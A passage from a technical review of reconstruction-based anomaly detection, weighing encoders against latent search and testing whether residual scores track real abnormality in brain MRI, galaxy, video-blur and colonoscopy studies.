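| GANomaly, patches of baggage X-rays | 7,110 | 2.66 | 0.569 | 0.643 |
| GANomaly, concealed firearms | 7,223 | 2.53 | 0.703 | 0.882 |

In 2018, these encoders were about 1,000 to 2,900 times faster than AnoGAN's search and more accurate in all four tests. Accuracy was modest in three of them, and GANomaly did worse than AnoGAN on knives (0.520 against 0.599). The methods also differ from AnoGAN in their networks and scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the search.

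Berg and colleagues found that an iterative search scattered codes all over the latent space, while an encoder trained jointly with the generator grouped the codes of similar images together. This grouping is useful for a score based on where a code lies, but it doesn't show that the encoder has found the best code for any particular image.

### What an encoder does with an anomaly

An encoder produces a code for every input, but training on normal data doesn't check the codes it produces for anomalies. In the U-shaped example, the anomaly (0.25, 0.9) could score anything from 0.25 to 1.15, depending on which allowed code the encoder produces. Two encoders with the same error on normal samples could give this anomaly very different scores.

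If the codes stay within the allowed region and the score measures the difference between images, the encoder can't push the score below 0.25. GANomaly's score has no such minimum, because two codes can match even when the images differ. An encoder can also output a code far outside the region used in training, and the generator may then produce images it would never produce from an ordinary code.

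For this reason, Haloui and colleagues added a layer that keeps the codes at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The f-AnoGAN encoder similarly keeps each number in the code within one standard deviation of zero. According to iamseungjun's summary, this consistently improved accuracy.

The encoder may map an unfamiliar digit to a familiar one, as a detector needs. When Haloui and colleagues trained a model on every digit except 4, it reconstructed a 4 as a 9. But this can't be relied on, because GANomaly successfully reproduced 2s when they were left out of its training data.

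Encoders make mistakes on normal samples too, probably more often on kinds that were rare in training. Running the encoder again gives the same code, so a restart can't correct a mistake. *Learning Global and Local Features of Normal Brain Anatomy* (2020) describes a compromise for brain scans, in which the encoder provides the first code and a gradient search improves it.

### Better search, worse detection

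Lüer and colleagues tested adding such a search, starting from the encoder's code. Reproductions became much better, but for anomalies as well as normal samples, and detection often got slightly worse. The search took 5 to 30 seconds per sample, compared with under 2 milliseconds for the encoder alone.

Lowering every sample's score doesn't necessarily improve detection, which depends on the order of the scores. Suppose a normal sample scores 5 and an anomaly scores 6. If a longer search lowers the normal sample's score to 3 and the anomaly's to 2, both reproductions are better, but the samples are now in the wrong order. Extra searching improves detection only if it lowers the scores of hard normal samples more than those of anomalies already close to the threshold.

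*When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) finds the same pattern in time series, with updates to the model instead of the code. The updates used only points labeled normal in the benchmark, so anomalies could not contaminate them. The updates lowered the reconstruction loss in all 180 test settings but did not reliably improve detection. Detection improved more where they lowered the scores of hard normal points more than those of borderline anomalies.

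A weak search can therefore work as a hidden restriction on the generator's range. If each step moves the code by at most $\eta$, then after $T$ steps

$$\|z_T-z_1\|\le T\eta,$$

where $z_1$ is the starting code and $z_T$ the final one. The detector can use only the part of the range that lies within reach of its starting points, and a better search enlarges that part. With a face generator, the 5,000-step search in *Image2StyleGAN*, together with an enlarged latent space, was enough to reproduce cats. The search in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, designed to find the best possible match, often reproduced images of a single colour as well as the generator's own images. A detector that should flag blank images would do better with a weaker search.

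But a limit on steps is a poor way to exclude anomalies, because it also excludes normal samples whose codes lie far from the starting point, and its effect depends on the settings. The smart-meter detector starts from codes whose numbers have a standard deviation of 0.1. Its optimiser moves each number by roughly 0.01 at most in a typical step, so over 300 steps a number can move by about 3, or 30 standard deviations. The search loss doesn't penalise this, so the step limit does little to keep the search among the codes used in training.

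A direct limit on the codes is easier to control. Haloui and colleagues add a penalty for improbable codes to the search loss. Lüer and colleagues use the length of the code. If a code has $d$ numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, its most likely length is $\sqrt{d-1}$, or about 9.95 for 100 numbers. A 100-number code of length 30 would practically never occur in training, so a match found there is weak evidence that the sample is normal. These limits can't exclude an anomaly whose code has an ordinary length.

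Extra computation is less risky when it doesn't pull the reproduction towards the sample. *Encoding Structure-Texture Relation with P-Net for Anomaly Detection in Retinal Images* (2020) describes a detector that passes each reproduction through the model again. With more passes, lesions looked more like healthy tissue, while the error on healthy images stayed about the same. Detection improved because the final image differed more from the diseased original.

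### Latent refinement in 2026

Wijayasiri, Bacarreza and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection*, use the effort of the search as evidence. They trained a GAN-based detector on images made from harmless Windows programs and tested it on malware. An encoder gives each program seven codes, one for each stage of the generator. After training, they froze the detector and adjusted only these codes, a step they call refinement.

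Each test allowed three small moves. At each move, a greedy search tried 47 options, including no change, and chose the one that best reduced the reconstruction error without moving the codes too far or away from those of harmless programs. A second version used a small network, trained by reinforcement learning on harmless programs, to choose the moves. Wijayasiri and colleagues expected harmless programs to need less adjustment than malware, so the new score includes the work done:

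$$s_R=s_0+\gamma_\Delta\Delta+\gamma_p d+\gamma_n n+\gamma_r e.$$

Here $s_0$ is the score before refinement, $\Delta$ is the distance moved, $n$ is the number of moves, $d$ is the final distance from the codes of harmless programs, and $e$ is the final reconstruction error. The weights were chosen from 225 combinations using validation data that included malware.

The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and three sources of random codes for training. Two were bell curves, with 512 and 48 numbers per code. The third also had 48 numbers but took them from photon counts in a quantum processor. The average AUCs were:

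| Source of codes | Before refinement | Greedy search | Learned moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, 512 numbers | 0.8420 | 0.8702 | 0.8713 |
| Bell curve, 48 numbers | 0.8586 | 0.8885 | 0.8905 |
| Photon counts, 48 numbers | 0.8570 | 0.8922 | 0.8935 |

Refinement with the new score raised the average AUC by about 0.03 to 0.04 in every case. Nearly all the gain came with the simple greedy search. The final difference between the two 48-number versions was 0.003, well within the variation between seeds.

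Wijayasiri and colleagues state that "improving reconstruction alone does not establish improved detection", and that their gains also reflect the new score terms and their weights. Their formula also keeps the original score $s_0$ in full, so a malicious program's first reconstruction error still counts after its reproduction improves. In AnoGAN, the improvement would erase that error.

Much of the gain may not depend on refinement. Each move has a length of 0.05, so three moves change the codes by at most 0.15, spread over 336 numbers in the 48-number versions. The final distance from the codes of harmless programs is therefore probably close to the starting distance. Adding the starting distance to the score without moving the codes might have given a similar improvement, but the experiment didn't test this.

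### Separating a failed search from a missing code

The most direct way to check the search is to run it on samples that the generator itself made. The generator can reproduce these exactly, so any remaining difference is search error. If the search often fails on generated samples, as Laloy and colleagues' searches did, a high score for a real sample is weak evidence of an anomaly.

Comparing images is better than comparing codes, since two different codes can produce almost the same image. Comparing codes is still a useful test of an encoder. Wijayasiri and colleagues generated images from known codes and encoded them again. The mean squared error of the recovered codes was 0.060 for codes of 48 numbers drawn from a bell curve, 0.075 for codes of photon counts, and 0.232 for codes of 512 numbers drawn from a bell curve. The detector with the highest final AUC did not have the encoder that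 recovered codes best, though the top two detectors were almost tied.

Real images usually lie slightly outside the generator's range, so adding a little noise to a generated image makes the test more realistic. The difference between the noisy image and the output of the code that produced the original is then equal to the noise. If the search ends with a larger difference, it has missed a better code.

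When the detector flags a real sample, one can repeat the search from many starts, including the encoder's code and the code of the most similar generated image. If a new start gives a much lower loss, the first search failed. If all the starts give the same high loss, it is more likely that the generator has no code for the sample, but the searches may all have ended in the same poor local minimum.

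Proving that no good code exists requires covering the whole latent space. Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ when the code moves by one unit, and every allowed code lies within a distance $r$ of some point on a grid. Then the lowest possible loss satisfies

$$e(x)\ge \min_{z\ \text{on the grid}} d(x,G(z))-Lr.$$

In the U-shaped example, $L$ is 1, and a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 26 points and an $r$ of 0.05. The lowest loss on the grid for the anomaly (0.25, 0.9) is 0.25, so no code can have a loss below 0.20. With 100 numbers per code, a grid with ten values for each number would have $10^{100}$ points. For generators with codes that long, the only evidence that no low-loss code exists is usually that repeated searches have failed to find one.

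Repeating the search only for flagged samples also biases the result. If the detector keeps the lowest loss, extra searches can lower a score but never raise it, so they may bring anomalies below the threshold along with normal samples. A fair comparison requires giving held-out normal samples the same extra searches and setting a new threshold from their scores.

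## Whether the measured difference tracks abnormality

Even if a generator produces only normal samples and the search always finds the best match, the detector still has to turn the residual into a score. The usual score adds up pixel differences, so a harmless difference spread over many pixels can count for more than a small abnormality.

### How a sum over pixels weighs a change

Take two scans of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1. The first is healthy, but every pixel is 0.05 brighter than in its reproduction, which hardly anyone would notice. The second contains a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels that is 0.5 brighter than the healthy tissue in its reproduction, and everything else matches.

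| Score | Healthy scan, slightly brighter | Scan with a small lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 204.8 | 12.5 |
| Sum of squared differences | 10.24 | 6.25 |
| Largest single difference | 0.05 | 0.5 |

With absolute differences, the healthy scan scores 16 times as high as the diseased one. Squaring the differences gives more weight to large ones, but not enough to reverse the order here. Scoring each scan by its largest single difference ranks the diseased scan first, but a healthy scan with one badly drawn edge pixel could then outrank a diseased one.

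*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) raises the same problem for networks that reconstruct MRI scans, where an average over the whole image can hide a small local error. The paper adds that this shows only that such errors can be hidden, not how often they are. Squaring also discards the sign of the residual, so a bright spot and an equally dark one get the same score. Someone who knows that the lesions are bright can keep only the positive residuals, but is then using information about the anomalies.

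A squared error also treats all normal samples as equally hard to reproduce. *ARES* (2022) points out that using it as a score assumes that every residual follows the same bell curve, wherever the sample's code lies in the latent space. Suppose plain normal images have errors of about 2 and complicated ones have errors of about 8. An error of 5 is suspicious for a plain image and unusually low for a complicated one, but a single threshold treats both alike. *ARES* proposes adjusting the score based on the sample's position in the latent space.

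Even a suitable distance can miss a mild anomaly if the model's ordinary errors are larger. *Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models* (2024) describes a test on brain PET scans, which show how much glucose the tissue takes up. The researchers artificially lowered the uptake to imitate Alzheimer's disease. Errors from imperfect reconstruction hid the difference caused by a slight reduction.

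### What structural and feature distances change

Structural similarity compares two images one small window at a time. If matching windows $x$ and $y$ have mean brightness $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, the similarity is

$$\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows have a similarity of 1.

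Suppose a window has equal numbers of stripes with brightness 0.4 and 0.6. One altered version is 0.1 brighter throughout, and another is a plain grey of 0.5. Every pixel is off by 0.1 in both versions, so both have the same pixel difference from the original. With the usual constants, the structural similarity to the original is 0.98 for the brighter version and 0.08 for the grey one.

A difference measure that is more sensitive to texture than to brightness is useful if texture matters and brightness varies harmlessly, but not if the anomaly is a smooth, slight change in brightness. With such a measure, a model that blurs the texture of normal tissue would probably give healthy scans high anomaly scores.

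A feature distance compares the outputs of a network layer instead of pixels, as in the second part of AnoGAN's score. The differences it detects depend on what the network has learned. Meissen, Paetzold and colleagues (2022) converted brain scans into feature maps and trained an autoencoder to reproduce these maps, with structural similarity in the training loss. They report much better detection on two datasets.

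In the later benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues, this method came third overall, after Disyre and ANDi. But unlike the other feature-based methods, it became less accurate on some groups of stroke patients when their scans came from scanners not represented in the training data. Frotscher and colleagues suspect that the measure remains sensitive to the scanner because it treats feature maps like ordinary images.

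They consider the choice of measure as important as the reconstruction, and note that nobody has yet designed one for brain MRI. All the methods they tested flagged more healthy tissue in older people than in younger ones, although the training scans covered ages up to 89. They attribute this to normal changes in the ageing brain, which a detector can correctly detect without having found disease.

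### A brightness threshold against trained models

In *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) asked how much a trained model improves on using only the brightness of the original scan. They used FLAIR, a common type of MRI scan in which tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions usually look bright. Their method has no model. It evens out contrast between scans, flags every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) above a brightness threshold, and discards flagged regions of fewer than 20 voxels.

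They compared its Dice scores with published results for trained models:

| Test | Brightness threshold | Trained model | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSLUB, multiple sclerosis | 0.374 | 0.333 | Variational autoencoder with a search |
| MSSEG2015, multiple sclerosis | 0.431 | 0.342 | f-AnoGAN |
| MSLUB, four central slices | 0.613 | 0.465 | Transformer |
| WMH, white matter lesions | 0.557 | 0.441 | Transformer |
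| BraTS, tumours | 0.738 | 0.759 | Transformer |

The first two rows are for the best trained model in the comparison. The transformer in the other rows estimates how probable each part of a scan's latent code is and treats improbable parts as anomalous. It also uses residuals, keeping only the positive ones to detect multiple sclerosis lesions.

The Dice scores are upper limits, because the researchers tried 100 thresholds on labelled test scans. The comparison with the transformer is also rough, since the scans were processed somewhat differently. On the first two tests, though, the thresholding method and the best trained model had nearly the same area under the precision-recall curve. A method with no information about healthy anatomy should not come this close if the trained models were making good use of what they learned about it.

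Meissen and colleagues suspect that the residual-based models found lesions mainly because the lesions were bright in the scan, and that subtracting a reproduction made the map worse. They acknowledge that their threshold can find only bright anomalies, but argue that residuals are limited too. For example, they don't think pixel differences can reliably detect the shrinkage that Alzheimer's disease causes in parts of the brain.

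*MedIAnomaly* (2024) reports a similar result with newer models. A brightness threshold had the second-best Dice score on the tumours in BraTS2021, ahead of diffusion-based methods.

### Why anomalies of ordinary brightness disappear

A year later, Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, looked for the cause. Suppose a model always produces healthy anatomy, but with small errors. If the healthy value of pixel $i$ is $h_i$ and the model's error is $e_i$, the reproduction is $h_i+e_i$. The detector ranks a healthy pixel $j$ above an abnormal pixel $i$ with value $x_i$ whenever

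$$|e_j| > |x_i-(h_i+e_i)|.$$

For example, suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.45 and the model reproduces it at 0.47. A lesion with a brightness of 0.55 leaves a residual of 0.08, while one with a brightness of 0.95 leaves 0.48. If the model is off by 0.15 at the edge of the brain, the edge has a larger residual than the first lesion but a smaller one than the second.

To measure the effect, the group used T2 scans, another common type of MRI, from healthy young adults. They put a disc of uniform brightness, with a radius of 20 pixels, at a random place in each test image. They used a blurred copy of the original healthy image as the reproduction, to imitate a model that removes every anomaly but loses some detail.

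Even slight blurring sharply reduced the average precision for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6. The average brain pixel has a brightness of 0.446, so this range covers the most common values in healthy tissue. Few healthy pixels are brighter than 0.6, and very bright discs remained easier to find.

Texture made almost no difference to detection. The group shuffled the pixels inside the disc, which destroyed the anatomy but kept the same brightness values. A person would notice the scrambled patch at once, but the method detected it about as poorly as a uniform disc of average brightness.

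They then replaced the blurred copies with reproductions from trained autoencoders. When the models received the healthy image, which had no anomaly to copy, those with longer codes did slightly better because they lost less detail. When the models received the image with the disc, as they would in practice, the order reversed because the more accurate models also reproduced more of the disc. Reducing the error $e$ is therefore not enough if the same change makes the model copy anomalies.

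The discs are simpler than real lesions, which also change the shape of the tissue around them. But the experiment explains why residuals had worked mainly on scans where lesions are bright. *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2022) fits this pattern. It reports state-of-the-art tumour detection using residuals from autoencoders trained to remove coarse noise, and says that this success was with bright lesions.

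### Trained models against brightness in 2026

In *MIRTO*, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) compared the brightness threshold with four newer detectors on 312 patients with brain tumours. Three of the detectors use residuals, and the fourth compares features with stored healthy ones. All four received only T2 scans.

T2 brightness performed worse than every detector. With false alarms set to average 20 cubic centimetres per patient, its Dice score was 0.44 to 0.46 below those of the residual-based models and 0.10 below that of the feature method. One likely reason is that T2 scans also show the normal fluid around the brain as bright, whereas FLAIR suppresses it.

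FLAIR brightness did better, although the comparison is uneven because the models never received FLAIR scans. When the researchers averaged the AUC across patients, FLAIR brightness beat all four detectors, leading REFLECT, the best of them on this measure, by 0.018. When they pooled all patients' voxels, it trailed REFLECT by 0.071. They suggest that brightness ranks voxels well within one scan but isn't on a common scale across scans. FLAIR brightness never had a higher Dice score than any of the residual-based models.

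Newer models therefore do add something beyond brightness, at least for large tumours. The three residual-based models found more than 90 per cent of large lesions but at most 12 of the 165 small ones, and they largely missed the same lesions. Most of the missed lesions had higher anomaly scores than the patient's typical healthy tissue but fell below the threshold.

Researchers usually clean up a residual map before using it, which can remove small lesions. *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) lists the common steps: smoothing the map, cutting away the edge of the brain, and deleting flagged areas of fewer than 7 voxels. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee tried a different clean-up that also deletes weak regions. For one diffusion model, it raised the Dice score by 0.085 but lowered the share of lesions found from 67 to 63 per cent.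 Nearly all the Dice gain came from the lower threshold the clean-up allowed.

They also found that a good result can come from something unrelated to disease. To decide which slices of a scan contain a tumour, they tried a score that measured only how much brain each slice shows. It did almost as well as the residual-based models, with an AUC of 0.884 compared with 0.887 to 0.907, because tumours tend to lie in the large middle slices. The models' maps did contain information beyond the amount of brain in each slice, since results were clearly worse with another patient's map, but the ordinary AUC for slices barely reflects that extra information.

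### When blurring makes a photograph look more normal

In the brain scans, faint anomalies got lost among the model's errors. Blur can even lower the score below that of a normal sample, as it did for the variational autoencoder that Yamaç and colleagues tested on sharp and blurred video frames. They report the match between an image and its reproduction in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this is

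$$10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}},$$

so a higher number means a closer match.

| Model | Match, sharp frames | Match, strongest blur | Average AUC, seven blur tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 27.6 dB | 37.0 dB | 0.133 |
| Plain autoencoder | 63.0 dB | 62.7 dB | 0.568 |
| Push-pull training | 43.4 dB | 30.5 dB | 0.889 |
| Push-pull with a second stage | 43.1 dB | 31.8 dB | 0.903 |

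For the variational autoencoder, these figures correspond to a typical error of 4.2 per cent of the pixel range on sharp frames and 1.4 per cent on blurred ones. Yamaç and colleagues explain that the penalty used to train it makes it reproduce normal images less accurately and can favour coarse patterns over fine detail.

The same model detected added noise almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so the score seems to follow the amount of fine detail more than the quality of the picture. Treating low scores as abnormal would raise the average AUC to 0.867 for blur but lower it to 0.002 for noise. The user would have to know which fault to expect, or flag both unusually high and unusually low scores.

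A different distance measure wouldn't necessarily help, because the blurred frame and its reproduction are very similar. The plain autoencoder reproduces sharp and blurred frames almost equally well, so its residual contains little information about blur. Push-pull training helps because it changes what the model reproduces.

### Satellite streaks and unusual galaxies

A high score can also be correct in a sense but useless. In *Anomaly detection in Hyper Suprime-Cam galaxy images with generative adversarial networks*, Storey-Fisher, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2021) searched 942,782 telescope images for unusual galaxies. Nobody had sorted the images, so they trained a Wasserstein GAN on all of them and relied on unusual images being rare. An encoder produced an initial code for each image, and ten search steps improved it.

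Images with satellite streaks or light from nearby bright stars scored more than five standard deviations above the mean. The generator had learned mostly from small, compact objects, and its best match for a streak was a row of them, with gaps that showed up in the residual.

A satellite streak is an anomaly by the definition used here, since it doesn't come from the process that produces images of galaxies. But the astronomers were looking for rare products of that process, such as merging galaxies and extreme star formation. The generator has difficulty reproducing both kinds of image, and the size of the residual can't be used to tell them apart.

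Like AnoGAN, the method calculates a pixel difference and a difference between discriminator features. Storey-Fisher and colleagues compared the images whose pixel difference was more than three standard deviations above the mean with those whose feature difference was that far above its own mean. The images with high pixel differences included many that were empty, noisy or damaged. Noise affects nearly every pixel, so it adds up to a large total, as the slight brightening did in the earlier example. The GAN also generates noise, in different places from the noise in the photograph, so the residual contains both.

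The feature difference selected more real galaxies with unusual shapes or colours, so the group used it alone. This left 13,477 images, or 1.4 per cent of the total. Many of these were still unwanted. About 45 per cent lay in areas of sky affected by bright stars, compared with 8.5 per cent of all the images.

To sort the rest, they looked at what kind of residual each image left as well as how large it was:

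1. Train an autoencoder to compress each residual image from 27,648 numbers to 64, which discards much of the noise.
2. Place the compressed residuals on a two-dimensional map, so that similar ones lie close together.
3. Browse the map by eye and pick out the interesting objects.

Images with red streaks formed a separate group on the map, and so did images with green patches of stray light. Storey-Fisher and colleagues sorted the interesting galaxies into categories by hand, but these categories didn't match regions of the map very clearly.

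The group published 45 interesting images. The pixel difference would have selected only 11 of them, and the pixel difference from a plain autoencoder only 2. This comparison overstates the advantage of the feature difference, because all 45 came from the sample it had selected. The other two scores may have selected interesting galaxies that it missed, though the group expected few. Telescope observations confirmed that at least one of the 45 was worth finding. It is probably a dwarf galaxy with few heavy elements and an extremely blue region of star formation.

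### Small polyps

Small polyps, growths in the colon that can develop into cancer, may barely change a colonoscopy image. In *Unsupervised Dual Adversarial Learning for Anomaly Detection in Colonoscopy Video Frames*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2019) warn that a model trained on images of the normal colon wall can therefore also reproduce a wall with small polyps.

Researchers trained several models on 13,250 frames without polyps and tested them on 290 frames with polyps and 677 without. The AUC ranged from 0.592 to 0.691 for existing methods and was 0.730 for their own GAN. All of these scores are far below what the same kinds of model achieve on handwritten digits.

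The size of the images may be part of the problem. To save computation, the group shrank each frame from 1,072 by 1,072 pixels to 64 by 64. A polyp 50 pixels across would then be about 3 pixels across and cover roughly 7 of the 4,096 pixels. If the model removed it completely and left a difference of 0.2 in each of those pixels, the polyp would add 0.28 to the squared error, less than the 0.41 added by an ordinary error of 0.01 in every pixel.

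Before training and testing, Liu and colleagues also removed frames that were blurred or showed water or faeces. A detector in a clinic would have to handle such frames. Water and faeces can cover much of the picture, so they would probably score far higher than a small polyp, as the satellite streaks did among the galaxies.
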